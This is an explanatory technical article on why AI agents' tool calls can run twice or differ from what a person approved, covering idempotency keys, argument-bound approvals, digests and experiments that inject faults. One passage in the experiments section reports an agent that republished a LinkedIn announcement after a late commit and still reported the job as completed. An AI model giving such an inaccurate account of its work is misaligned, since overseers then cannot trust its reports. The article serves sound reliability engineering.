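# Repeated and altered tool calls in AI agents: idempotency keys and approvals tied to exact arguments

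## Why an agent's action can happen twice or differ from what was approved

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as programs that search a database, send email or move money. The model acts by producing a *tool call*, a structured request that contains a tool name and arguments. Software outside the model carries out the request. A *read* is a call that only fetches information, while a *write* changes something outside the agent. That change, such as a card refund, is the write's *effect*.

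Even when a model chooses the correct write operation, its effect can happen twice or differ from what a person approved. It happens twice when some part of the system repeats a successful call because it has no record of the success. It differs from what was approved when the approval never covered the action that ran, or when something changed between the approval and the action. Both problems are older than language models. Duplicates occur in payment systems, and stale permissions occur in operating systems when a program checks a permission and relies on it a moment later.

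The main remedy for duplicate actions is the *idempotency key*, an identifier that the caller sends with a write request. The service uses the key to carry out the write at most once and to answer repeated requests with the stored result. The main remedy for altered actions is the *bound approval*, which is valid for only one recorded action. Software compares that record with the action about to run. Agents create a new difficulty for both remedies, because a language model may write a slightly different request when it tries again.

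### The path of a tool call

Consider a support agent at an online shop. A customer paid $120, one item arrived broken, and the model concludes that the shop should return $40. A supervisor must approve every refund. The model writes something like this:

```json
{"name": "refund",
 "arguments": {"charge": "ch_120", "amount": 40,
               "currency": "usd", "reason": "damaged item"}}
```

A model cannot run anything itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The program around the model, called the *harness*, extracts the arguments from the model's tool request, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model stops requesting tools.

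A refund request passes through several more pieces of software between the harness and the customer's card. A tool wrapper turns the arguments into a web request in the payment service's format. A network library sends that request and waits for a reply. The payment service checks the request and *commits* the refund, which makes it durable, and nobody can withhold it after that. The reply then returns to the model through the same software.

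Many agents send their tool calls through a server that follows the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of that standard, gives a call much the same form as the one shown above. The standard does not prevent repetition. An operation is *idempotent* if carrying it out many times has the same effect as carrying it out once. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), notes that the protocol does not directly enforce idempotency and that implementers may overlook it.

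The refund in the example can be duplicated because it is partial. If the service had returned all $120, a second full refund would fail harmlessly because nothing would be left to return. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of agents working with deliberately faulty services, classes the refund in its simulated billing service as naturally idempotent. But a $120 charge can cover three $40 refunds, so the service has no obvious reason to reject the second.

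### What a timeout leaves open

Suppose the supervisor approves a refund, the harness sends it, and the network library reports a timeout thirty seconds later. The timeout means only that no reply arrived in time, so the refund may still have gone through.

In *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, an engineering article from the payment company Stripe, Leach lists three ways a call can fail. The connection may never open, the service may fail partway through the work, or the service may finish but lose the connection before it can reply. Retrying is safe if the connection never opened, but after a later failure the caller can't tell whether the action took effect. Li adds the *late commit*, in which a request still in transit takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting.

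For the refund, the possibilities come out like this:

| What happened to the first request | Returned if nobody acts | Returned if the agent sends a new request | What an immediate lookup shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network lost it | $0 | $40 | No refund |
| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | $40 | $80 | The refund, if the listing is up to date |
| It is still in progress | $40 | $80 | No refund yet |

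*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) scores agents' decisions in much the same situations. The paper notes that a lookup that finds nothing is consistent with all three, since some services take time to show a completed write. An explicit server error also leaves the outcome uncertain. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises developers to treat a status 500 error as indeterminate, because the operation may have taken effect anyway.

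This state is called an *unknown outcome*. If the agent always assumes the request failed, it will sometimes return $80, and if it always assumes success, the customer will sometimes get nothing. The agent can check the refund listing before retrying, which is called a *read-back*. This prevents a duplicate if the refund has gone through and the listing is current. But the first request may commit late, after the agent has checked and found no refund. The agent then sends a second request, and both take effect. Li proves that, for a write with no idempotency key, no policy based on read-backs alone can both ensure the write happens and rule out a duplicate, unless the longest time a request can stay in flight is known.

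### Where repeats come from

A request may be repeated without any record of it reaching the model. Many network libraries retry requests automatically. Stripe's can, with defaults that depend on the library, its version and the developer's settings. In one of Li's test conditions, which imitates common defaults, the client resends a request up to three times after a timeout or server error without reporting this to the model. Networks and message queues can also deliver one request twice without an error, which engineers call *redelivery*.

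A developer who expects network failures may add another retry loop in the tool wrapper, which multiplies the number of possible requests. If the wrapper makes three attempts and the library sends each one up to four times, one refund can produce twelve requests. Keys that the library generates may not prevent duplicate refunds, because each call to the library can get a different key. Stripe therefore advises any application that retries across separate calls or restarts to create one key for the operation, save it and send it with every attempt.

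The harness may also repeat a step, particularly if it hands work to background processes that can crash. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a worker that asks a code host to merge a change, receives a success reply and crashes before recording it. The scheduler finds no record that the step finished, so it sends the step out again. Jarmak considers this correct, since a missing record doesn't show that the step was completed. Jarmak also distinguishes the logical work (one refund) from the attempts to do it, which may be many.

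Long-running agents save *checkpoints*, copies of their state from which a run can resume. Restoring a checkpoint rewinds the agent's state but doesn't undo actions it has already taken in the outside world. If the last checkpoint was saved after a refund was approved but before it was paid, the resumed workflow treats the refund as pending and pays it again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) works through this sequence for an invoice payment in LangGraph, a framework for building agents.

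The model itself can also repeat an action. The Model Context Protocol recommends passing tool errors, including failures of the service behind the tool, to the model so that it can correct itself and retry with adjusted parameters. This is sensible when the error concerns a date in the wrong format, but dangerous when the outcome of the first call is unknown, because the action may already have happened. The software underneath the model can resend a stored request byte for byte, whereas the model composes a new one from the conversation and may give the reason as "item arrived broken", write the amount as 40.00 or add $5 for postage.

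*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces a class of failures to agents that write a subtly different request after restarting from a checkpoint. The server treats the request as new, and a second payment goes out. The usual advice to make tool calls safe to retry doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the retried call will be identical to the original. A resumed workflow may send an altered call if the run passes through the model again before it reaches the tool; otherwise it repeats the original call. Letting the model generate the idempotency key is risky for the same reason. In Li's experiments, an agent could create a new key for its second attempt, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, which left the service with two keys for the same piece of work.

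A service that receives a second request for a $40 refund has little information to tell whether it is a mistake or a refund for a second broken item. Message numbers don't reliably identify repeats, because the Model Context Protocol requires a new number when a client resends a call with extra input that the server asked for.

### At most once, at least once, exactly once

Engineers classify delivery by how many times a message may arrive. Under *at-most-once* delivery, the sender never resends the refund request, so it arrives once or not at all. Under *at-least-once* delivery, the sender resends the request until it gets an acknowledgement, so it arrives one or more times. The customer and the shop both want the $40 refunded *exactly once*, but the sender can't guarantee that alone when the network can lose replies. The usual solution combines at-least-once delivery with a receiver that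 issues the refund only once, however many copies of the request arrive.

Jarmak warns against reading too much into an "exactly once" label on workflow software. Such software can record a result once in its own history, but it cannot combine that record and a commit in someone else's payment system into a single step. If it records "refund done" before sending the refund, a crash between the two steps leaves a record of a refund that was never sent. If it sends the refund first, a crash at the same point means the refund goes unrecorded.

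Li counts any excess execution as a duplicate, even if the agent later reverses it, because a refunded double charge was still a charge. By that standard, an agent that reverses the second $40 transaction has still failed to act exactly once.

### The path of an approval

The Model Context Protocol recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call and that the client show the tool's inputs before sending them. It doesn't prescribe a particular interface. In the refund example, the supervisor's approval goes through its own five steps, and at any of them the action can end up different from what the supervisor approved.

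1. Proposal. The model writes the call and the harness holds it. If the model keeps working in the meantime, it may write a second version.
2. Display. The harness turns the call into a question: "Refund $40 to this customer?" A summary leaves things out. If it omits the charge, the supervisor has no chance of noticing that the call names the wrong one.
3. Decision. The supervisor answers, perhaps an hour later. By then a colleague may have refunded the customer over the phone. The call is unchanged, but the reason for it has gone.
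4. Storage. The harness saves the answer, and what it attaches the answer to determines how much the answer covers. That could be the conversation, the tool's name, a number for the call or the full arguments. An approval attached only to the name "refund" would cover $400 as well.
5. Execution. The harness takes the pending call, fills in defaults, looks up anything that the arguments only point to (such as "the latest charge") and sends the result. Any of these substitutions can produce an action that nobody saw. So can an update to the tool: the NSA guidance notes that a server which users already trust can often change its capabilities or its access to data without a new approval.

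Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, distinguishes approvals that go stale from approvals that never matched the request. A stale approval was valid when the agent read it, but someone then withdrew it or rewrote the script it covered. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, because the system checks a condition at one moment and relies on it later. The other kind of mismatch can occur even if nothing changes. In Santos-Grueiro's example, the approval for ticket 42 is still live, but the request is for ticket 99, and neither ticket has changed. Rechecking whether the approval is live would catch a withdrawal but not the wrong ticket.

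### Duplicates, unapproved actions and tampering

A duplicate call can pass every check on its content. If a supervisor approves a $40 refund and the network library resends the call after a timeout, the second request is identical to the one the supervisor saw, but the supervisor agreed to only one refund. If the model instead raises the amount to $45 before the first send, only one refund goes out, and an idempotency key does not stop it. Both faults can also occur together. If the $40 refund goes through but the reply is lost, and the model tries again with $45, the customer receives $85 on an approval for $40.

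*Resume Means Resume* (2026), which is about workflow software that pauses and restarts, also separates the question of whether the approval matches the action's true content from the question of whether the workflow uses the approver's answer only once.

All of this can happen by accident, and an attacker can cause much of it deliberately. In the invoice case from *Safe to Resume?*, the attacker controls only the remote service that supplies a receipt after the payment, and cannot modify the payment service, forge the approval or alter the checkpoint mechanism. A second payment still goes out because recovery starts from the checkpoint before the first payment. An ordinary crash at the same point could also cause a second payment. A *replay*, meaning an old request or approval that is presented again, can also be accidental or malicious.

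An attacker can choose the worst moment, though. If they can edit stored data, they can change both the action and the record of what the supervisor approved so that a plain comparison of the two won't reveal the change.

### Digests and authentication codes

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a *digest*. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same digest, but changing one character gives a digest that looks unrelated. If the function is sound, nobody can in practice find two different inputs with the same digest. A harness can therefore store the digest of the call the supervisor approved, compute the digest of the call about to run, and block the call if they differ.

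A digest depends on the exact bytes of a call, so two copies of the same refund call will have different digests if one gives the amount as 40 and the other as 40.00, or if they list the arguments in a different order. Software that compares digests therefore needs a *canonical form*, one agreed way of writing out a call. Free text is harder to standardise. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds idempotency keys by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. Under that scheme, if the content included the reason for the refund, a model that rephrased the reason would produce a new key.

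Anyone can compute a digest, so an attacker who can replace the stored call can replace the stored digest to match. A *message authentication code* prevents this by mixing in a secret key. Only someone who holds the secret can produce the right code for a given piece of data, and a holder checks a code by computing it again. HMAC is a standard way of building such a code from a hash function. (The secret key is unrelated to an idempotency key, which only identifies an operation.)

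Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* covers calls that pause while the server asks the user for something. The server may give its saved state to the client, which sends it back with the repeated request. If that state influences authorization, the server must protect it with an HMAC or a similar method and reject any state that fails the check. The standard also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the important parameters, so that the state is useless to another user or for another request. The state can still be used twice for the same request before it expires, because a copy passes the same check as the original. A server that needs each state to work only once has to enforce that separately, for instance by recording which states it has already accepted.

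## How an idempotency key returns the original result

An idempotency key identifies one piece of work, so that a service can recognise a repeated request for it. Helland (2012), in *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition*, illustrates this with a bank withdrawal. A request to withdraw $1 billion is not idempotent, because every repeat takes out another billion. It becomes idempotent when reworded as a request to process withdrawal XYZ for $1 billion unless the bank has already done so.

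A service could detect repeats without an idempotency key by hashing the parameters of each request and treating an identical request from the same caller as a repeat. *Making retries safe with idempotent APIs* (Featonby, 2021) explains why Amazon prefers not to do this. The method may be reasonable for creating a database table, since a caller who sends the same request twice in quick succession probably wants one table. It fails for renting a virtual server, because the caller may want two identical ones. The refund has the same problem, since two broken $40 lamps would call for two identical refunds. Amazon therefore asks callers to supply an identifier and treats a request as a repeat only if it reuses an earlier one.

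Clients usually send the key in a header, a labelled line at the top of a web request. In Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the reference page for its payment API, the company allows keys of up to 255 characters, suggests long random ones and advises against including personal data such as email addresses. Once the tool wrapper has converted dollars to cents, the refund request looks roughly like this, with K1 standing in for a long random key:

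```
POST /v1/refunds
Idempotency-Key: K1

charge=ch_120&amount=4000
```

Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose common rules for this header. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not a finished standard. Version 07, dated October 2025, expired on 18 April 2026. Jena and Dalal list Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay among the companies that use a header of this name, while PayPal has its own header and Square puts the key in the body of the request. They also caution that a client can't assume an unfamiliar server will support idempotency keys. A server that doesn't may ignore the header and issue the refund again.

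### The algorithm

The following pseudocode handles a refund in a service that keeps its keys and its refunds in one database:

```
handle(account, key, params):
    if params are invalid:
        return an error                      # store nothing

    d = digest(canonical form of params)

    claimed = insert (account, key, d, "in progress")
              unless (account, key) already has a record

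    if not claimed:
        record = read (account, key)
        if record.digest != d:
            return "key used with other parameters"
        if record.status == "in progress":
            return "still running, try again later"
        return record.response               # the original result

    in one transaction:
        response = carry out the refund
        mark the record "finished" and store response
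    return response
```

A separate job deletes old records.

The service looks up the key together with the caller's account, because two shops might both use "order-1001" as a key and neither should receive the other's refund. Jena and Dalal also warn that if keys are easy to guess, an attacker may use them to fetch other clients' stored responses. They recommend combining the client's key with attributes known only to the server to form the lookup key.

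Checking for the key and inserting it must be a single step. If the service first looked for K1 and then inserted it, it could process two copies of the request at the same time, find no key for either, and issue two refunds. A database can prevent this with a uniqueness rule on the pair of account and key, so that only one of the two insertions succeeds.

The digest lets the service notice when a client reuses a key with different parameters. Jena and Dalal call the digest an *idempotency fingerprint*, and their draft permits a checksum of the whole request or of selected fields. The choice matters more for agents than for ordinary software, because a model may reword the reason for a refund when it retries. If the fingerprint covers the reason, the service rejects the reworded retry, which prevents a duplicate but withholds the original result. If the fingerprint covers only the charge,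 amount and currency, the service returns the original refund. The fingerprint should still cover the amount, because otherwise a request for $60 would receive the successful response for $40.

A digest also saves space. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* advises against storing entire payloads for this purpose because this can slow the service down. Amazon's practice varies, since Featonby describes storing the original parameters. In Powertools, an AWS developer toolkit, the record holds the key, a status, two expiry times, the response and a hash of the payload.

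One of those expiry times applies only while the work is in progress. In the pseudocode, a crash just after the insertion would leave K1 "in progress" with no refund behind it, and every retry would get the answer "still running". The expiry time lets another attempt take over. The takeover is safe only if the final transaction also checks that the claim still belongs to the attempt making the refund. Without that check, a slow attempt could resume after its replacement had started, and both could issue the refund.

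### What happens to each kind of request

A request with a new key goes ahead normally. If it fails before any work begins, for instance because a parameter is invalid or the caller has sent too many requests, Stripe stores no result, so the caller can fix the problem and try again.

If the key belongs to a finished request with the same parameters, the service returns the earlier result. Stripe's API v1 returns the saved status code and body. According to Stripe, a replayed response also carries the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`, so a harness can tell it from a new one.

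Featonby describes a slightly different rule for Amazon's virtual servers, where a repeated launch request gets a response with the same meaning as the first but with up-to-date details. In his example, the first response lists the server as "pending". A repeat a few minutes later lists the same server as "running", and a repeat after somebody has shut it down lists it as "terminated". Amazon doesn't launch another server for either repeat.

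The service could instead answer the repeated request with an error such as "resource already exists". That would also prevent a second effect, but Featonby objects that the caller could not tell whether its own earlier request or somebody else's had created the resource. An agent that reads "already refunded" has the same problem, because a colleague may have issued the refund by phone. The original response, with its refund number, shows the agent that its own request produced the refund.

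When a request reuses the key of one that is still running, the service has no result to return yet. The IETF draft recommends responding with status code 409 (Conflict). Stripe tells clients to wait and retry with the same key and parameters. If an agent instead treats the 409 as an ordinary failure and tries again with a new key, it can start a second operation.

Stripe and Amazon's server-launching operation return an error when a request reuses a key with changed parameters. AWS calls its error `IdempotentParameterMismatch`, and the draft recommends status code 422. Featonby reasons that the customer probably wanted a different outcome, so this may not be the same request. The service cannot safely return the old result, and it cannot safely treat the new request as separate work because the caller has labelled it as a repeat.

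If a client needs to change a request's parameters, Stripe advises checking that the original operation did not succeed and is not still running before sending the corrected request under a new key. An agent that responds to a mismatch error by generating another key skips this check.

Keys also expire. Stripe keeps v1 keys for at least 24 hours and may delete them after that. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, the newer API v2 recognises a repeated request for 30 days if it goes to the same API within the same account or test environment. For virtual servers, Amazon keeps the record for as long as the server exists, plus enough time for late requests to arrive or become invalid. The IETF draft lets each service choose the period but requires it to publish any expiry policy it has.

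Once a service has deleted a key, it treats a request with that key as new. Helland warns that a message may arrive again even after a long while, so no fixed period covers every possible repeat. An agent can send a very late repeat when it resumes from a checkpoint. For example, a run that crashes on Friday and resumes on Monday may send the saved key K1 after Stripe has deleted it. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe tells clients not to retry with either the old key or a new one. They should look up the refund, inspect the request in Stripe's dashboard and check the notifications Stripe has sent. If the outcome is still unclear, they should contact support before repeating the operation.

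Services differ most in how they treat failures. Stripe's API v1 stores the first result even if it is a status 500 error, and every retry with that key gets the same error for as long as Stripe keeps the record. Stripe tries to repair failed operations after an incident, but it doesn't update the stored response and can't guarantee that it will resolve every case. The customer may therefore have received the $40 even though retries with K1 still return an error. The agent has to check whether the refund exists before it tries a new key, which could issue a second refund.

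API v2 instead reruns the failed or partly failed work under the same key, without repeating side effects, and returns an updated response. If the work can no longer succeed, Stripe returns an error with the reason. This suits a client that keeps retrying. The v1 rule is simpler for the service, which never has to work out which parts of a failed request it can run again, but the client has to work that out instead.

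### Four retries of the $40 refund

Suppose the shop sends K1 with a $40 refund, Stripe's v1 commits it, and the network loses the reply. The customer has $40, though the agent doesn't know it. The result now depends on the next request:

| Next request | What the service does | Total returned |
|---|---|---|
| K1, $40 | Returns the response for the original refund | $40 |
| K2, $40 | Issues a second refund | $80 |
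| K1, $60 | Rejects the request because the amount differs | $40 |
| K1, $40, after the service has deleted K1 | Issues a second refund | $80 |

The same key also protects against a late commit. If the original request is still in transit when the agent resends it with K1, the service acts on whichever copy arrives first and does not issue a refund for the other. Li proves that resending a request under one key until an acknowledgement arrives is enough for exactly-once behaviour, provided the service executes the request for each key at most once.

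The limit on refunding more than the original charge offers much weaker protection. According to *Create a refund*, Stripe allows repeated partial refunds until the entire charge has been returned, and rejects a request for more than the amount left. The $120 charge covers three $40 refunds, so only a fourth request fails, after the customer has already received three times the intended amount.

More generally, if the charge is *C* and the refund is *a*, an accidental second refund passes whenever 2*a* ≤ *C*. On a $120 charge, a duplicate refund of up to $60 would pass, but a duplicate $70 refund would fail because only $50 would remain. The ceiling happens to block duplicates of large refunds, but small ones, which a shop might be most inclined to leave to an agent, can repeat several times.

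Two of the outcomes in the table appear in *Multiple refunds on same payment id*, a thread on the payment company Square's developer forum. A developer wanted to make several refunds on one payment but sent the same key each time. When the amount was different, Square rejected the request and reported that the key had already been used for another amount. When the amount was the same, the request appeared to work, but Square returned the first refund's number. Square behaved correctly in both cases, and the developer needed a new key for each intended refund. Keeping the same key for too long can therefore block legitimate work, and the failure is easy to miss when the reply looks like a success.

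### Why the key and the refund must commit together

The algorithm depends on the last transaction, in which the service issues the refund and marks K1 as finished. A *transaction* is a group of database changes that either all take effect or all fail. Featonby says the service must record the key and make every change the request calls for in one transaction. Otherwise it could record the key without creating the resource, or create the resource without recording the key.

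Helland writes that any program that receives messages can record a message as processed before doing the work, after doing it, or in the same transaction. The first two options leave the same gaps as in workflow software. If the service marks K1 as finished and crashes before paying the customer, it answers the retry as though it had paid.

If the service records K1 only after making the payment, which Helland calls the most common arrangement, a crash between the two steps can lead to a second payment. Both requests carry the correct idempotency key, but the service has no record of the first payment, so it treats the retry as a new request.

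Committing the refund and the finished key in a single transaction closes both gaps, because a crash then leaves either both or neither. Helland considers this the easiest option for the application but notes that it is often unavailable, because messages and data tend to be stored in separate systems. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* likewise treats requests that change only local data as the simpler case.

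Card refunds are harder because the payment service may have to instruct a bank, and the bank's commit is not part of the service's own transaction. The service can save the instruction in the same transaction as the key record and send it only after the transaction commits. Helland describes this arrangement for outgoing messages. If the service sent the instruction earlier, the transaction could still fail, leaving the bank with an instruction for a refund that the service had no record of.

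The message to the bank can also get lost or arrive twice, so it needs a fixed ID too. Jarmak describes a worker that durably records what it is about to do, along with an ID for the operation, before committing the operation in the outside system. If the worker crashes before recording completion, its replacement finds the pending record and retries with the same ID. The outside system must then return the earlier result, reach the same final state or require someone to reconcile the records. AWS likewise advises services to pass the token to every service they call, each of which must do its own check.

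A gap anywhere in this chain can cause a duplicate. Helland points out that a service may subcontract work without its caller knowing. A refund tool might accept K1 from the harness and then call the payment service without it. If the tool crashes after the payment but before recording it, its next attempt pays again, even though the harness did everything correctly.

Time limits on unfinished work carry the same danger. AWS's Powertools can expire an in-progress record if a function times out halfway through, so that a retry can run. If the function had already sent the refund to an outside service that doesn't support idempotency keys, the retry sends a second refund.

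If an outside service doesn't support idempotency keys, the developer has to risk either repeating an action or missing it. AWS lets developers choose between these risks for steps in its long-running functions. By default, a step runs at least once, which suits an idempotent write. For charging a card, AWS's sample code selects at-most-once execution for each attempt and turns off retries. This avoids a second charge from a retry, but the customer may not be charged at all.

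### A false error followed by an identical request

Besides getting no reply, a caller can receive a definite report of failure that is wrong. Yin (2026), in *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions*, describes a deployed cryptocurrency agent that wrongly reported a failed swap of 200 USDT (tokens worth about a dollar each), and a retry repeated the swap. According to Yin, this can happen when a network node returns a transaction's identifier and then withdraws it seconds later, so the agent reports a failure even though the transaction goes through.

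Yin's system handles duplicate web requests with an *idempotent receiver*, a component that recognises a repeated delivery before it reaches the part that acts. This is useful for *webhooks*, automatic web requests that one system sends to notify another of an event. Suppose the shop's returns system sends a webhook asking for the $40 refund, receives a false error and sends an identical request eight seconds later. The repeat contains nothing suspicious, but if both deliveries carry the same key, the receiver returns the first result. Jena and Dalal's list of existing implementations includes Twilio, a communications company that puts an idempotency token in its webhooks.

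Without a key from the sender, the receiver can only compare the content and timing of requests. Powertools can make a key by hashing the whole event or a chosen part of it, and a developer can set a period during which matching requests count as duplicates. A one-minute period would catch the repeat after eight seconds, but it would also block a genuine refund for a second $40 lamp if a matching request arrived within that minute. A five-second period would miss the repeat. It is better for the sender to include an identifier for each return, which the developer can then choose to hash.

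### Conditional writes

A service can also prevent some duplicates by making a write depend on the current state. The caller sends the state it expects, and the service performs the write only if that state still holds. The rule against refunding more than the remaining charge is a loose condition of this kind, and the website company Wix offers a tighter one.

Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* describes an optional parameter, `previouslyRefundedAmount`. For a $25 refund on a charge with no earlier refunds, the caller sets it to $0. The first request succeeds and raises the refunded total to $25, so an accidental copy that still gives $0 no longer matches that total. The same method would stop a copy of the $40 refund, even though $80 of the charge remains.

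Unlike a key, this condition also detects changes made by other people. If a colleague has already refunded the customer by phone, the agent's request fails. With only K1, the service would have accepted the request because the key was new. The condition can also prevent a duplicate when the original request commits late. If the original and its retry both specify $0, the service accepts whichever arrives first and rejects the other.

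The protection disappears if the agent updates the condition between attempts. Suppose the first refund succeeds but its reply gets lost. The agent looks up the refunded total, finds $40, and sends another request with `previouslyRefundedAmount` set to $40. The condition is now true, so the customer receives a second refund, for a total of $80. A client that automatically refreshes stale values would do this every time. Repeating the request under K1 would have returned the result of the original refund.

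Wix says callers can skip the parameter if they query the refunded total immediately before creating a refund. That is reasonable when nothing else is in progress. After a timeout, however, the original refund can commit after the query, so the caller doesn't see it and may create a second one.

A failed condition also gives the agent less information than a replayed response. It shows that the total has changed, but not whether the agent's own request or a colleague's changed it. A service could support both methods, using the key to recognise the agent's own repeats and the condition to catch other people's refunds. It should look up the key first. Otherwise a harmless retry of a completed refund would fail the condition, because the original refund changed the total.

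### The Model Context Protocol's idempotent hint

When an agent reaches the payment service through the Model Context Protocol, the refund tool may have a label called `idempotentHint`. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains this label in a post on *tool annotations*, which are optional descriptions that a server attaches to its tools. A value of true means a client can safely call the tool again with the same arguments, for instance after a failure. The default is false, so a client should assume that an unlabelled tool is unsafe to repeat. Many servers provide no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they follow the defaults.

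The hint describes a tool in general and does not identify any particular refund. If a server labels its refund tool idempotent by mistake, a client may resend the $40 request after a timeout, and nothing in the protocol will stop the second payment. Even when the hint is false, a network library may resend the request on its own. The protocol's maintainers state that annotations "aren't enforcement" and that clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the Model Context Protocol's documentation for one of its software development kits, also tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

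Even an honest label covers only calls with the same arguments, which a model may change when it retries.

As of March 2026, the annotations consisted of a display title and four hints, with no field for an idempotency key. The maintainers listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features, covering matters such as trust, sensitive data and secrets, but none proposed idempotency keys. They also suggested that any proposal whose value depends on an annotation being true belongs elsewhere, such as in the authorization layer or the software that runs the tools. An idempotency key fits that description because it is useful only if the service acts on it.

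A tool's developer can still add a key as an ordinary argument. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a similar design for business software. Each tool's description names the fields that serve as its idempotency key, and tools that change data enforce the keys that callers supply. Pan and Hou note that the Model Context Protocol treats tools as black boxes, so these tools can run behind it without changes to the protocol.

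Adding the key argument can also change the correct value of `idempotentHint`. A refund tool that takes only a charge and an amount should set the hint to false, because two identical calls produce two refunds. If the tool also requires a key and the service enforces it, two identical calls include the same key and produce one refund, so the tool can accurately set the hint to true for as long as the service keeps the key.

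## Experiments that inject faults into agents' actions

Many tools don't accept an idempotency key. Researchers have used proofs and *fault injection* to study whether an agent can retry calls to these tools safely by first checking whether the earlier call took effect. In fault injection, they deliberately break a system at a chosen point and record what happens. Because they control the simulated service, they know whether a $40 refund went through even when the agent doesn't.

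### Two proofs about retrying

Li's first proof concerns a write that is not idempotent and accepts no idempotency key. Suppose the $40 refund is such a write, and the request times out at time *t*. Either the network has lost the request, or it is still in transit and will commit after a further delay *d*. The agent can look up the customer's refunds any number of times, but the listing may lag by a time *λ*.

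Suppose a policy relies only on what the agent can observe, and guarantees that the customer is refunded within a time *T* whenever the network loses the request. The agent can meet this guarantee only by sending the refund again, so it must resend by *t* + *T*. If the original request is late rather than lost, and *d* is greater than *T* + *λ*, every lookup up to *t* + *T* returns the same answer as it would for a lost request. The agent therefore resends, the original request then commits as well, and the customer receives $80.

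The argument depends on the policy always completing the refund. An agent that never resends will avoid duplicates but leave lost refunds unpaid. An agent that resends at random half the time will halve both problems. The argument also fails if the agent knows the longest time a request can stay in flight, because it can wait that long, allow for the listing's lag, and then check the listing for the refund. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

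The second proof shows that a key removes the dilemma. It assumes that the service executes the request for each key at most once and answers repeats with the original outcome. If the request is a batch of writes, a repeat must resume where the interrupted batch stopped. The agent resends the request with the same key until the service acknowledges it, so the request takes effect at least once. Every copy, including retries and network duplicates, carries this key, so the service doesn't execute the request again.

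This works only if the first request includes the key. If the agent sends the refund without a key and adds K1 only when it retries, the service can't connect the two requests. The service must also keep the key for as long as copies of the request might arrive.

### Faults in a simulated company

Li built a simulated company called LIMBO to test how agents behave. It has six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. An agent receives an ordinary job, such as charging several customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team. The instructions end with a request that every action happen exactly once. During the job, LIMBO applies one of twelve kinds of fault to a chosen write.

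The agent gets the same timeout after a lost request, a lost reply or a late commit, so it cannot tell from the timeout which fault occurred. In the main experiment, a late commit takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sends the request. The agent can wait on a simulated clock, look up records where the service allows it, or ask a simulated human operator for help. A program then grades the run against a ledger of every committed effect.

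Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies. Most used a minimal harness, and the rest used GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent or OpenAI's Codex CLI. In the ordinary version of the services, only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent write accept a key: customer charges and posts to one social platform. In a second version, all of them do. The table gives the share of episodes with each fault that ended in a duplicate:

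| Fault | Six frontier models, ordinary services | Four models, ordinary services | Four models, keys on every non-idempotent write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply lost after the write succeeded | 0.5% | 9% | 4% |
| Server error reported although the write succeeded | 8% | 21% | 6% |
| Late commit | 56% | 61% | 9% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 74% | 7% |

The six frontier models are GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The group of four is GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, a weaker Microsoft model that raises the group's rate for lost replies.

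Frontier models rarely duplicate a write after a lost reply because they usually check whether it took effect before trying again. This check misleads them when the write commits late, after they have looked. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 got a timeout while publishing an announcement on LinkedIn. It checked the recent posts, didn't find the announcement, and published it again, and then the original appeared. The agent reported the job as completed.

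When a request is redelivered, the service reports success, so the agent sees no error to respond to. GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.4 mini in this case, with rates of 74% and 75%. Only an idempotency key on the original request can prevent this kind of duplicate.

When Li offered keys on every non-idempotent write, the overall duplicate rate for the four models fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached a key in 98% of episodes with a fault, guided only by the tool descriptions and the request to act exactly once. After late commits, they retried 432 requests with the original key, and none of these retries created a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of the retries created duplicates. In two cases an agent made up a new key for its retry, and both retries created duplicates.

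LIMBO's refund tool can only refund whole charges, so the $40 partial refund is closer to LIMBO's customer charges, which can be duplicated but accept idempotency keys. Among the frontier models, writes of this kind ended in duplicates in 1.5% of the episodes where a fault hit a write that took effect, including those that committed late.

### Waiting compared with using keys

An agent that knows how late a request can be can wait before repeating it. Li measured the downside of waiting by adding a rule to the harness for the same four models. When an agent tried to repeat a write with an unknown outcome, the harness held the repeat until a set time plus the listing's documented lag had passed since the original request. It then looked for the original write's effect and let the repeat through only if it found none.

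In one set of runs, the original call always committed after 90 seconds. In the other, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, with a median of about six minutes. The figures below are percentages of episodes in which every action happened exactly once, and times in simulated minutes per episode.

| Rule | Success with a 90-second delay | Success with variable delays | Average time with variable delays |
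|---|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 39% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
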